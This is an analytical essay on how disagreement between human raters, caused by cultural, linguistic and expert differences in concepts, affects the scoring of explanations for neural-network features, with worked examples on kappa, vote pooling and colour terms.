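In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the variants of a concept in a population. Their first experiment had 1,799 participants, all in the United States. Each answered 36 questions about one assigned animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time.

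The researchers then sorted participants into groups with similar answers, adding a group only if it improved predictions of people's answers enough. To allow for noise, they assumed that two people in the same group match 88% of the time, the rate at which people matched their own answers. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more they would find in a larger sample, they used a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They concluded that at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning exist even for common nouns.

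The paper also reports that agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the concepts, and that two people picked at random are therefore as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures can't be right if they are simple shares of matching answers. If a fraction $p$ of people choose one of two answers, two random people match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never less than a half. With about 90 people per concept, 33% would be impossible. An average of 50% would require almost every question to split people evenly, but the paper's results include questions on which nearly everybody agreed. The 50% is probably some other statistic, and it is poor evidence of how often people disagree.

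The evidence from the groups is better, and a second experiment supports it. In that experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. They gave the same answer when asked again 86% of the time, and the method found six to 11 groups per animal. Nearly everyone thought that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

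The number of variants still depends on how much variation the method treats as noise. Participants saw both copies of a question in one session, so some may have remembered their first answer. If so, the 88% figure overstates how stable their concepts are, and the method will have found too many groups.

People can also judge similarity differently but draw the same concept boundaries. Two people can disagree about whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale and still pick out the same photographs of seals. The ten to thirty variants therefore don't imply that raters would split into thirty groups over a feature labelled "finches". The variants matter more when a rater has to say what several different things have in common.

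Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, looked for the source of such differences. They found that some people rely heavily on biological kinds when judging animals, while others do so much less and give slightly more weight to things like habitat. The preference carried over somewhat to objects such as trains and vases, with a correlation of 0.33. Pairs of people with different preferences were less likely to succeed in a communication task. If a feature fires on seals and penguins, a rater who thinks about habitat may call it "animals of cold seas" and find it coherent, while one who thinks about biological kinds may see a mixture of mammals and birds.

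People who agree on a definition may still disagree about which cases fall under it. Hampton and Passanisi (2015), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, asked people which features matter most to a category and which examples are most typical of it. People were more consistent with themselves than with each other on both tasks. But across five samples, pairs of people who gave similar answers about the features did not tend to give similar answers about the examples. This is a problem for any score based on whether raters write similar descriptions, such as Colin and colleagues' agreement score, because raters who choose the same words may apply them to different images.

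People are also bad at noticing when their own concept is unusual. Marti and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The average guess stayed close to two thirds whether the true share was near zero or near 80%. So a researcher labeling features alone, or a rater reporting confidence, provides little evidence that other people would read the label the same way.

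### Agreement beyond chance

Studies usually summarise disagreement in a single number. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but this can be high just because both raters give the same answer nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

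Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations, each accepts 95, and they agree on 90. By chance they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Each rater rejected five explanations, but they never rejected the same one, so the 90% agreement is no evidence that they can recognise the same bad explanation. If each had accepted half of the explanations and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.8. The same arithmetic applies when both raters say no 95% of the time, which is common when they are looking for a rare concept.

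Raters can agree closely about SAE features. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes what activates a feature, what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is amplified, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and make words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated the plausibility of 40 of these descriptions on a five-point scale. They also labelled each feature as "equivalent" (the input and output concepts are the same), "shift" (the concepts differ but are clearly linked) or "break" (there is no coherent link).

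| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, five-point scale | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (weighted) |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Relation label | 70% | 0.576 |

The highest and lowest kappas aren't directly comparable. The 0.841 is a weighted kappa, in which each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. The 0.576 is an unweighted kappa, which counts all disagreements equally. But the kappa for the pass-or-fail version of the plausibility rating is also unweighted and is still 0.826, so the researchers seem to have agreed more about whether an account was plausible than about which relation it described.

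For the relation labels, agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.576 imply that chance agreement ($p_e$) was about 29%. If two people use three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is at least 33%, so these two must have used them in different proportions. They may have drawn the line between "equivalent" and "shift", or between "shift" and "break", in different places. With only 40 features and one round of labelling, it isn't possible to tell whether each would draw it in the same place again.

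Kappa alone doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in concepts, so it helps to look at which labels people confuse. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) does this for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The most common disagreement, both overall (1,448 cases) and in every batch, was between "negative" and "neutral". The paper attributes it to indirect criticism that can pass for a statement of fact. In batches five to seven, however, kappa fell because annotators confused all the labels with each other more often. The paper treats this as a fault in the process that better procedures could correct without removing the real ambiguity.

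### What pooling does to a split vote

Oikarinen and colleagues combine several votes on an image into a probability that the concept is present. Suppose that $m$ raters vote and $k$ of them say yes. If $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the probability of the concept being present before anyone has voted, the pooled label is

$$P = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{k}\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

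The formula assumes that each image has one correct answer, that every rater is equally likely to get it wrong, and that raters err independently. Under these assumptions, any other answer is an error.

With the 2025 version's 13% error rate and 1% prior, three yes votes out of three give a probability of about 0.75 that the concept is present. Two out of three give about 0.06. These probabilities are low because the concept is assumed to be rare, so mistaken yes votes are a likely explanation. At the 23% error rate the team later estimated, even three yes votes would give only 0.27 with the same prior.

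That caution makes sense for a photograph of a lizard. But suppose that 60% of people would always say that the running goose is in flight, 40% would always say that it isn't, and nobody is making a mistake. Three raters chosen at random will all say yes 22% of the time, giving a label of 0.75, and will split two to one in favour 43% of the time, giving a label of 0.06. The average label over all possible trios is 0.19. If 18 of 30 raters say yes, the label is 0.999. If 12 of 30 do, it is about one in nine million. The formula turns a moderate difference of opinion into near certainty, and adding raters makes this worse, because the formula was designed to find a single correct answer and there isn't one here.

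The groups that Verheyen and Storms found for sports show how this could affect an explanation's score. A simplified example has 50,000 photographs, including 100 each of tennis, darts and hiking. A feature fires equally strongly on all the tennis and darts photographs and on nothing else, and its explanation is "sports". All the raters count tennis as a sport, but 40% also count darts and not hiking, while 60% also count hiking and not darts. The score is the correlation between the feature's activations and the labels.

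| Labels used | Correlation for "sports" |
|---|---|
| Raters who count darts (40%) | 1.00 |
| Raters who count hiking (60%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled votes of 30 raters per photograph | 0.50 |
| Share of yes votes for each photograph | 0.80 |

For 40% of readers, "sports" is a perfect description of this feature. Pooling the answers gives the description the majority's score and hides that the feature's boundary matches a common human concept. Using the share of yes votes instead of the pooled label gives 0.80, which isn't how well the explanation works for any reader. To see what happened, a researcher has to track each rater's answers separately.

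If raters had differed only in their cut-offs, they would all rank the photographs in the same order. The share of yes votes would then show roughly how far each photograph meets a common criterion.

### The case for pooling and the case against

The best reason to pool raters' labels is that careless mistakes can outnumber the votes that reflect a rare concept. If raters made mistakes 13% of the time and a researcher kept the raw share of yes votes, every photograph without a flying bird would get an average label of 0.13. That wouldn't mean 13% of people have an unusual concept of flight, so researchers need some way to remove the noise.

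Oikarinen and colleagues tested their formula on cases that suit it. To measure the error rate in the 2025 version, they picked five neurons with "clear unambiguous concepts" such as lizard. This is a reasonable way to measure raters' carelessness, but it doesn't show how the formula performs on concepts like "sports". Applying the same error rate there would count lasting differences between raters as carelessness.

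Pooling cut the number of ratings roughly fivefold, mostly by replacing a fixed 1% prior with the SigLIP model's estimate for each image. With the fixed prior, the formula did about as well as a simple majority vote. SigLIP therefore has a lot of influence when raters disagree, and it can decide a label that appears to come from people. For example, two yes votes out of three give a probability of 0.06 if SigLIP's estimate for a flying bird is 1%, and 0.87 if its estimate is 50%.

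Researchers who want to keep the disagreement use the term human label variation for differences that reflect real ambiguity or different points of view. They argue that majority voting throws away information about both. Chew and colleagues take a middle position, offering a statistical check of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several personal ones. This could help researchers choose between pooling the labels, modelling each annotator separately and keeping the whole distribution of answers. Identifying lizards would probably pass as a task with one shared truth, but judging whether a feature's input and output are "equivalent" might not.

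Some experimental evidence suggests that models work less well when people's uncertainty is discarded. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied models that first estimate human concepts and then use them to make a prediction. A model might estimate whether a chest X-ray shows a fracture before deciding whether the X-ray is normal, and a doctor can correct the estimate. Such models usually learn from labels of 0 or 1, on the assumption that the person correcting them is certain. When the researchers simulated people who were unsure, the corrections became much less useful, even at low levels of uncertainty. Training on labels between 0 and 1 made the models more robust, although too much uncertainty in those labels did harm.

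Collins and colleagues mainly studied doubt within one person, which has different causes from disagreement between people. A rater may be unsure what a bird's tail looks like because a branch hides it, and a second photograph would settle the question. A label of 0.6 could come from one person who is 60% sure or from ten people who are all sure, six of whom say yes. The experiments support recording one person's doubt, but they don't show that a system would benefit from averaging two incompatible concepts.

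Higher agreement isn't always an improvement either. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studies people who label events in videos with help from a model. It points out that annotators may agree more because they place the start of an event less arbitrarily, or because meaningful differences between them have disappeared, so it measures the timing of events separately from their labels. Instructions can have the same effect as a model's suggestions. If a researcher tells raters to count a bird as flying only when no part of it touches the water, they will agree about the goose, and kappa will rise. The score will then be clearer, but it will measure how well the explanation works under the researcher's definition, which a reader who sees only the words "birds in flight" won't know.

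A study could separate careless mistakes from lasting differences by showing each rater some of the images twice. Repeating a fifth of them would raise the cost of Oikarinen and colleagues' 1,000-pair study from $2,160 to about $2,600. If raters changed their answers on 12% of the repeated images and all of those changes were slips, the slip rate would be about 6% per answer, because an answer changes only when the rater slips on one showing and not the other. Disagreement between raters well above what that rate predicts would point to borderline cases or different concepts.

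Finding out which groups of raters share a concept would take many more raters. Marti and colleagues had about 90 people answer questions about each word, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues had three raters per image. Recruiting that many people might be feasible for a few features whose explanations matter a great deal. The groups would also depend on whom the researchers recruited. Marti and colleagues describe their participants as relatively homogeneous and suggest that studies of different cultures may find more diversity.

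## Differences between cultures and languages in concept boundaries

If all the raters come from one place and share a concept boundary that people elsewhere draw differently, repeating questions and comparing raters won't reveal the difference. Those raters will agree with each other and repeat their answers, so their answer key will look reliable. Any such difference adds to the variation that Marti and colleagues found within the United States.

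### A feature that fires on half of blue

English has one basic word for blue, while Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Greek has a similar pair, *ghalazio* and *ble*. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) gave English and Russian speakers a timed task with blues from both sides of the Russian boundary. The Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when they had different Russian names. *Language and Color Perception*, a study of Mongolian and Chinese speakers, reports that a competing verbal task disrupted this advantage but a spatial one did not, which suggests that people were using the words as they looked.

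Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are blue, half of them goluboy and half siniy. A feature fires equally strongly on the 50 goluboy images and on nothing else. English-speaking raters who look for "blue" select all 100 blue images. The feature fires on 5% of the images, the raters select 10%, and the overlap is 5%, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.10}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}\,\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.69$$

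Russian-speaking raters who look for "goluboy" select exactly the 50 images on which the feature fires, and the correlation is 1.0.

A researcher who saw only the English score would have little reason to look further. The best method in Oikarinen and colleagues' study averaged about 0.2, and the figures in *Beyond Top Activations* use green, the top band, for explanations that score at least 0.25. On the two-photograph test, which is lenient towards broad descriptions, a participant who believes the feature responds to all blues would choose correctly about 97% of the time.

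*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares simulated networks modelled on Russian and on English colour terms. Different shades of blue produced more dissimilar activity in the Russian version (11.93 against 7.92 on the study's scale), while shades of green produced almost the same dissimilarity in both (7.08 and 7.05). This suggests that vocabulary can affect where a network separates colours, though these networks imitate parts of the brain and are very different from a commercial image model.

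### When "light blue" is not an option

One objection is that English speakers can tell light blue from dark blue and can say "light blue". *Language and Color Perception* describes experiments with Korean colour terms that English lacks, in which Korean and English speakers had the same thresholds for telling colours apart. If people can write explanations in their own words, one may well write "light blue", and the score will then depend on where English-speaking raters draw the line between light and dark.

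| Label | Images that raters select | Overlap with the feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 100 | 50 | 0.69 |
| "Light blue", with the line in a different place | 50 | 40 | 0.79 |
| "Goluboy" | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, English speakers count ten of the siniy images as light blue and leave out ten of the goluboy images. Using the phrase "light blue" closes about a third of the gap. It would close the whole gap if the two groups drew the boundary in the same place, so the objection is a good one wherever raters are free to use phrases.

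It fails when a benchmark has a fixed list of labels. Broden's eleven colour names, which Bau and colleagues applied to every pixel, don't include "light blue". The names come from work at Inria, a French computing institute. Its *Color Naming* page says that researchers collected 100 Google Image results for each of the eleven basic colour terms of English, using queries such as "red+color", and learned from them which name goes with which pixel value.

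If each of the 1,000 images were one flat colour, the goluboy feature would cover half of the blue area and nothing else. Its Network Dissection score for "blue" would be 0.5, more than twelve times the cut-off of 0.04, so the method would label the feature a blue detector. No rater takes part in that step, so nobody could object that the feature ignores dark blue. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Eleven Color Names for Image Understanding* that using only the eleven English terms may limit how well such systems tell colours apart. A longer list would help, but only with the distinctions its compilers thought to include.

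English can also have separate words for things that another language groups under one. Some languages use a single name for blue and green, according to the review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*. Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes 100 blue and 100 green ones, and a feature fires on exactly those 200. The labels "blue" and "green" would each correlate with the feature at 0.67. An English-speaking researcher might record that the feature mixes two concepts, while a speaker of one of those languages would see a single colour.

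The same review also supports the view that people everywhere divide the world in much the same way. It reports three colour distinctions that seem close to universal: black from white, warm colours from cool ones, and red from the rest. On this evidence, languages differ in how finely they divide the colour range but share some of the main divisions.

### Which meanings line up

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They assumed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Using text from Wikipedia, they found each word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were equally near the word's translation in another language. For example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful", "love" and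 "delicate" in English (similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51), but the French equivalents are much further from "beau" (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20). The alignment score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions.

Even English doesn't align perfectly with itself. When the researchers compared two different collections of English text, the average score was 0.53.

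| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time, close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |
| Branch | 0.12 |

Thompson and colleagues think that numbers and family terms align well across languages because a few simple relations connect the words in each set. "Mother" differs from "daughter" by a generation in any language that has both words. They found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment, although they expected concrete words to align best if languages merely name categories that everyone perceives. Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers have more similar cultures, even after they allowed for geography and shared history. That link was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body.

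The method measures which words appear near each other in writing, so a score of 0.12 for "feather" doesn't mean that people in different countries would disagree about which photographs show feathers. French *plume*, for instance, can mean a feather or a pen, so it appears in sentences where "feather" wouldn't, but a French speaker can still recognise a feather. Alignment scores also correlated only moderately with people's judgements of how similar translated words are (0.33 for Dutch and English, 0.29 for Japanese and English).

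The researchers also used existing data in which speakers of six languages had named the same 750 pictures, a task closer to what raters do. For a picture of a clothes hanger, every Spanish speaker said "percha" and 77% of English speakers said "hanger", but only 33% of Italian speakers gave the most common answer, "appendino". Pairs of languages that differed more in naming agreement tended to have lower alignment for the word. So if a feature fired on clothes hangers, a team in Madrid might report complete agreement among raters and a team in Rome might report little agreement, even though both had shown the same pictures.

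Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found more similarity between languages in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They compared 35 languages using Wikipedia and 38,500 short essays that English learners wrote for a language test. When they sorted words into ten bands from abstract to concrete, the more concrete bands were more alike across languages (the correlation between concreteness and similarity was 0.82 in Wikipedia and 0.78 in the essays). Words for food and body parts vary less than words like "injustice" and "democracy".

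Lewis and colleagues attribute their conflict with Thompson and colleagues to sampling. Thompson and colleagues chose words from 21 subject areas and looked only at near neighbours, whereas Lewis and colleagues drew 10,000 words from the whole vocabulary and compared every pair. This difference matters because languages were more alike in how they arrange words within a cluster, such as foods, than in how they relate one cluster to another. The difference in correlation was consistent but modest, at 0.038 in Wikipedia and 0.058 in the essays. Lewis and colleagues had expected something like this from an older argument by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who noted that feathers, wings and beaks occur together in the world, so speakers of any language have a reason to group them.

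The strongest universalist result comes from a 2016 study by Youn and colleagues of which meanings share a word, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian. They found that neighbouring or culturally similar languages were no more alike in this respect than languages picked at random, as one would expect if the pattern comes from something all humans share. Thompson and colleagues got the same result from a similar analysis of a larger database. They argue that words may acquire new senses in similar ways everywhere while people use the resulting words differently. As evidence, they report that their own measure explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in Dutch–English similarity judgements as the shared-word measure did. Lewis and colleagues re-examined the 22 basic words in the 2016 study, including "water" and "sun", and still found moderate differences, which grew with geographical distance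 for 20 of the 22.

These studies suggest that raters from other cultures would give much the same answers for a feature that fires on herons or dogs. Their answers are more likely to differ for a feature that represents something abstract or combines things from different parts of life. If a feature fires on both weddings and harvests, whether it seems like one idea may depend on how closely a rater's language connects the two. This is an inference from how people use words, since neither team asked anyone to label a feature.

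The learners all wrote their essays in English, but their word associations still showed traces of their first languages. These traces were weaker in essays with high marks. Recruiting fluent English speakers from many countries as raters would therefore add some variety, though probably less than recruiting raters who work in their own languages.

### What people draw

People who use the same word may have different concepts in mind. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences in 2.6 billion drawings from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to sketch something while a neural network tries to recognise it. The drawings cover 344 concepts and come from 236 countries and territories.

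The researchers used an image model to group drawings that look alike. The median concept had two common forms. Nearly everyone draws a donut the same way, while pizza is drawn as a slice or a whole pizza, watermelons have nine forms, and crows have 21. These counts are better read as numbers of common pictures than as numbers of concepts. Fish, for example, has two forms, one facing left and one facing right, but both show the same concept of a fish.

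To compare countries, Pera and colleagues measured how strongly each country favours each form. If three quarters of a country's pizza drawings are slices and half of everyone else's are, the odds of a slice are three to one there and even elsewhere, giving a ratio of 3. Countries with similar ratios across many concepts count as similar. The resulting map has recognisable regions, such as South America and the post-Soviet states. The researchers compared it with a map based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and habits. The drawing-based map matched the survey map 32% more closely than a map based on word meanings did.

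Part of that advantage probably comes from how the researchers built the word map. They gave each country the values of its main language, so Australia and the United States have the same similarity to Italy. The map based on each country's own drawings can reflect cultural differences between English-speaking countries, which the word map treats as identical.

The sample is also uneven, with players in the United States making 41.3% of the drawings. Pera and colleagues limited this effect by using at most 10,000 drawings per concept from each country, but they know nothing about the players' age or education, and they inferred each player's country from an internet address. The main comparison with the survey covers only 51 countries. The dataset also contains only drawings that the game's network recognised, and the network was trained on earlier players' drawings. If people in a country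 with few players draw something in an unfamiliar way, the network is more likely to miss it, so the measured differences between countries may be too small.

Even a complete set of drawings would show which example of a concept comes to mind first, not where people set the concept's boundaries. Someone who sketches a slice of pizza will still say that a photograph of a whole pizza shows pizza. The example that comes to mind first could affect the descriptions that raters write more than their answers to yes-or-no questions.

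### Who does the rating

Raters in interpretability studies come from a small part of the world. Oikarinen and Weng used three raters per neuron, all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and had at least 10,000 approved tasks. The raters in *Beyond Top Activations* met nearly the same requirements and earned five cents per task, or about $12 an hour.

Some answer keys depend on even fewer people. All of Broden's scene labels and many of its object and part labels come from an early version of ADE20K, a collection of images of everyday scenes. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) explain that a single expert annotated the images, inventing new categories along the way. They preferred one person because different annotators name the same things differently.

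Zhou and colleagues had the expert annotator label 61 of the images again six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label, and 6.0% differed because the expert used another name, such as "truck" for a large "car". They also asked two outside annotators to label 20 images. Even the closer of the two disagreed with the expert on 58.5% of the pixels, mostly because the outsider hadn't marked some objects at all. Different names accounted for 14.9% of pixels, about two and a half times the expert's own rate. The comparison is rough because the image sets were different and small, but it suggests that Broden's labels reflect some lasting habits of one person, in addition to any that this person shares with a wider culture.

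Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed sampling in 206 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. The studies came from explainable AI, a neighbouring field that mostly tries to explain a system's decisions to its users. Of the 206 studies, 99 (48.1%) did not report the participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 87 (81.3%) sampled only people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, 11 had mixed samples, and nine sampled only people from elsewhere. The United States appeared in 53 studies, compared with 13 for the United Kingdom and 12 for Germany.

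The conclusions were often much broader than the samples. Of the 107 studies, 75 made at least one claim about people or users in general, and 63 of those had tested only WEIRD participants. In 193 of the 206 papers, Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect the results.

Peters and Carman suggest one way in which culture might affect how people respond to explanations. Psychologists have found that people in countries such as the United States tend to explain behaviour by a person's inner states, while people in countries such as India and China more often point to roles, rules and circumstances. Most explainable-AI systems give the first kind of explanation, so they may suit some users better than others. Peters and Carman say that nobody had tested this, and none of the 206 studies they reviewed compared how people respond to the two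 kinds of explanation. Their review shows that the studies' samples are narrow, but not how much the results would change with broader ones. It also ends before researchers began using SAEs to interpret language models.

### A new answer key from seven Europeans

Oikarinen and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a source of correct answers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to test models. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. If the labels that Oikarinen and colleagues used have similar faults, some of the raters' answers they marked wrong were right.

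Changing the labels also changed which models scored higher. With the old labels, the image classifier EffNetV2 beat SigLIP2 by 87.1% to 85.8%, but with the new ones, SigLIP2 led by 88.4% to 88.2%. Some of the change may come from a looser scoring rule, which accepts any correct label when an image has several.

The seven annotators had training that crowd workers rarely get. They differed in age and education, and discussed hard cases, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. All had a European background, from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how the team understood some classes, such as the abaya, a long, loose robe that many women in the Gulf states wear. The annotators learned about it from material online.

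If the annotators drew the line between abayas and other long robes differently from people who grew up with the garment, the project's quality controls probably wouldn't reveal it. The annotators recorded their working definitions in a shared table, which made their labels consistent, but Volkov and colleagues note that a wrong definition there would affect every image in the class. A feature that exactly matched the boundary used in the Gulf would then lose points, and the annotators' agreement with each other would make the lower score look reliable. Nobody has checked whether this happened with abayas, and there is little reason to expect it for most of the classes, such as computer keyboards and suspension bridges.

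### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have rescored the same features with raters from different cultures, so how much the scores would change is unknown.

*Jury Duty* (2026) has the closest design. Five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China answered the same questions about the same images on five-point scales, and also rated how subjective each question was. But they were evaluating the images, not a model's features. The researchers chose questions on which the two cultures might plausibly differ, which would tend to exaggerate the gap between them. They also required every annotator to be fluent in both cultures, which they think probably narrowed it.

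For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) recruited raters in ten countries to judge whether computer-generated images met local expectations, for example about weddings or greetings. Each country's raters saw images made for that country, so the study can't show how two groups would judge the same image. It does show that recruiting raters by country is practical, since the researchers found at least 25 people per country through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and generally required them to have been born and mostly raised there. Agreement within countries on how well an image fitted its description was low, at 0.32 on a measure similar to kappa.

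That low figure matters for anyone planning the missing study. Even two groups of three raters from the same city would produce somewhat different scores, so a researcher would need at least two groups from one country and one from another to tell a cultural difference from ordinary variation between groups. At Oikarinen and colleagues' prices, having three such groups score 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs would cost about $6,500. Language models would be cheaper than human raters, but they can have cultural biases of their own.

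Translation is a harder problem than cost. A Russian translator translating the explanation "blue" has to choose goluboy, siniy or both, and each choice produces a different score. Colin and colleagues' clicking task would avoid this because participants don't read or write descriptions. If Russian and English speakers clicked equally well on the goluboy feature but scored its written label differently, the difference would come from their words for blue, not from their ability to see what the feature responds to.

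## Experts, lay raters and who may define a term

Suppose a feature in a vision model fires only on photographs of elms. A botanist would soon name it, but most crowd workers could say only that the photographs show trees.

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 photographs, 500 show trees, and 50 of those show elms. A feature fires equally strongly on all 50 elm photographs. Its correlation score depends on who does the rating.

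| Label | Raters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tree" | Anyone | 0.31 |
| "Elm" | Crowd workers who guess yes for half of the trees | 0.22 |
| "Elm" | Crowd workers who say yes to every tree | 0.31 |
| "Elm" | Botanists | 1.00 |

Workers who can't tell elms from other trees do best by accepting every tree, which only brings "elm" level with "tree", so the vaguer description never does worse than the exact one. Averaging over more workers doesn't help, because the average answer for every tree approaches the same value and the score goes back to 0.31.

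Oikarinen and colleagues concede that their own evaluation might favour simple descriptions over ones that need domain knowledge. They can estimate how often crowd workers make errors and correct for it, but they can't improve the workers' knowledge. They suggest that comparing descriptions in a specialised field may require expert raters.

### Elms and beeches

It isn't obvious why a botanist should overrule a crowd worker. If an ornithologist and a crowd worker disagree about whether a goose running along the water is in flight, they may just have different concepts. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to treat elms differently. The argument goes roughly like this:

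1. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. The concept he attached to each word was the same, that of a common tree that sheds its leaves.
2. Even so, when Putnam used the word "elm" it applied to elms and not to beeches, just as it does for everyone else.
3. So the concept in a speaker's head does not settle which things the speaker's word applies to.
4. Some people in the community can tell elms from beeches, and everyone else relies on them in cases of doubt.
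5. So the community as a whole, including its experts, settles what "elm" applies to.

*Putnam*, a teaching handout, condenses the first three steps into two premises and a conclusion. Someone might object that Putnam's concepts of elm and beech must have differed in some way he hadn't noticed. Putnam replied by imagining a distant planet where people use the words "elm" and "beech" the other way round. An exact duplicate of Putnam there has all the same thoughts, but the duplicate's word "elm" applies to beeches.

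Many people wear gold rings and care whether the gold is real, but only a few need to know how to test it. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

On this argument, a crowd worker who accepts a photograph of a beech as an elm is wrong by their own standard, because they use "elm" for whatever botanists can identify as elms. The New Statesman quotes a philosopher, Sawyer, as saying "We're all externalists now". Externalism is the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

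But Putnam claimed only that every language has some words of this kind, and he gave "chair" as a word that isn't. His argument also concerns what a word applies to, which is a narrower question than which things belong together.

### Experts who sort differently

Psychologists have tested whether experts agree about which things belong together. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) asked landscapers, park maintenance workers and taxonomists to sort trees into groups. The maintenance workers and taxonomists produced groups fairly close to the scientific classification, while landscapers tended to group trees according to their own goals. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how well each of 48 trees exemplified the category. The two groups' ratings followed different patterns, and neither group simply rated the most average trees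 as the best examples.

Expertise doesn't always bring people's groupings closer to scientific ones. Medin, Ross and colleagues, in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, cite a study in which commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish matched the scientific classification less well than novices' did, and another in which expert birdwatchers' groupings of birds matched it better than novices' did. They suggest that the experts' goals explain the difference. Birdwatchers' goal of identifying species fits the scientific classification, whereas a landscaper's goals do not.

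If goals alone explained how experts categorize things, experts with the same goals and activities should end up with the same categories. Medin and colleagues tested this with 32 experienced anglers in Wisconsin. Sixteen were Menominee, members of a Native American people, and 16 were European Americans from the same area. The groups did not differ significantly in age, education or fishing experience, which averaged 44 years for the Menominee and 37.5 for the European Americans. Both groups caught mostly the same kinds of fish, using mostly the same methods.

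Each expert sorted cards with the names of 44 kinds of fish into groups that "go together by nature", then merged and split the groups and explained the reasons. Every expert's sorting fitted one shared pattern to some extent, and that pattern accounted for just over 57% of the variation. But the Menominee experts' sortings also resembled each other in ways that this pattern didn't capture, and their reasons were very different from those of the other experts.

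| Reason for a group | Majority culture | Menominee |
|---|---|---|
| Biological family or body form | 62% | 33% |
| Use or value to people | 32% | 27% |
| Habitat or other ecology | 6% | 40% |

Eleven of the 16 Menominee experts mentioned rivers, streams, lakes or ponds, compared with two of the majority-culture experts. Twelve majority-culture experts had a group of undesirable or "garbage" fish, compared with five Menominee. Only the majority-culture experts counted suckers among the garbage fish.

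Suppose a feature fires on trout, suckers and shiners, which often live in the same water, and two experts who have each fished for about forty years try to label it. The Menominee expert might immediately call it "river fish". The majority-culture expert might see a prized fish, a garbage fish and some bait, and conclude that the feature mixes unrelated things.

The disagreement would probably shrink if both experts saw the label "river fish" and had to say which fish it covers. Medin and colleagues' further experiments suggest that the two groups know much the same things but organise them differently, so some of that knowledge comes to mind more easily. In interpretability, the choice of expert may therefore matter more when experts write explanations than when they check them.

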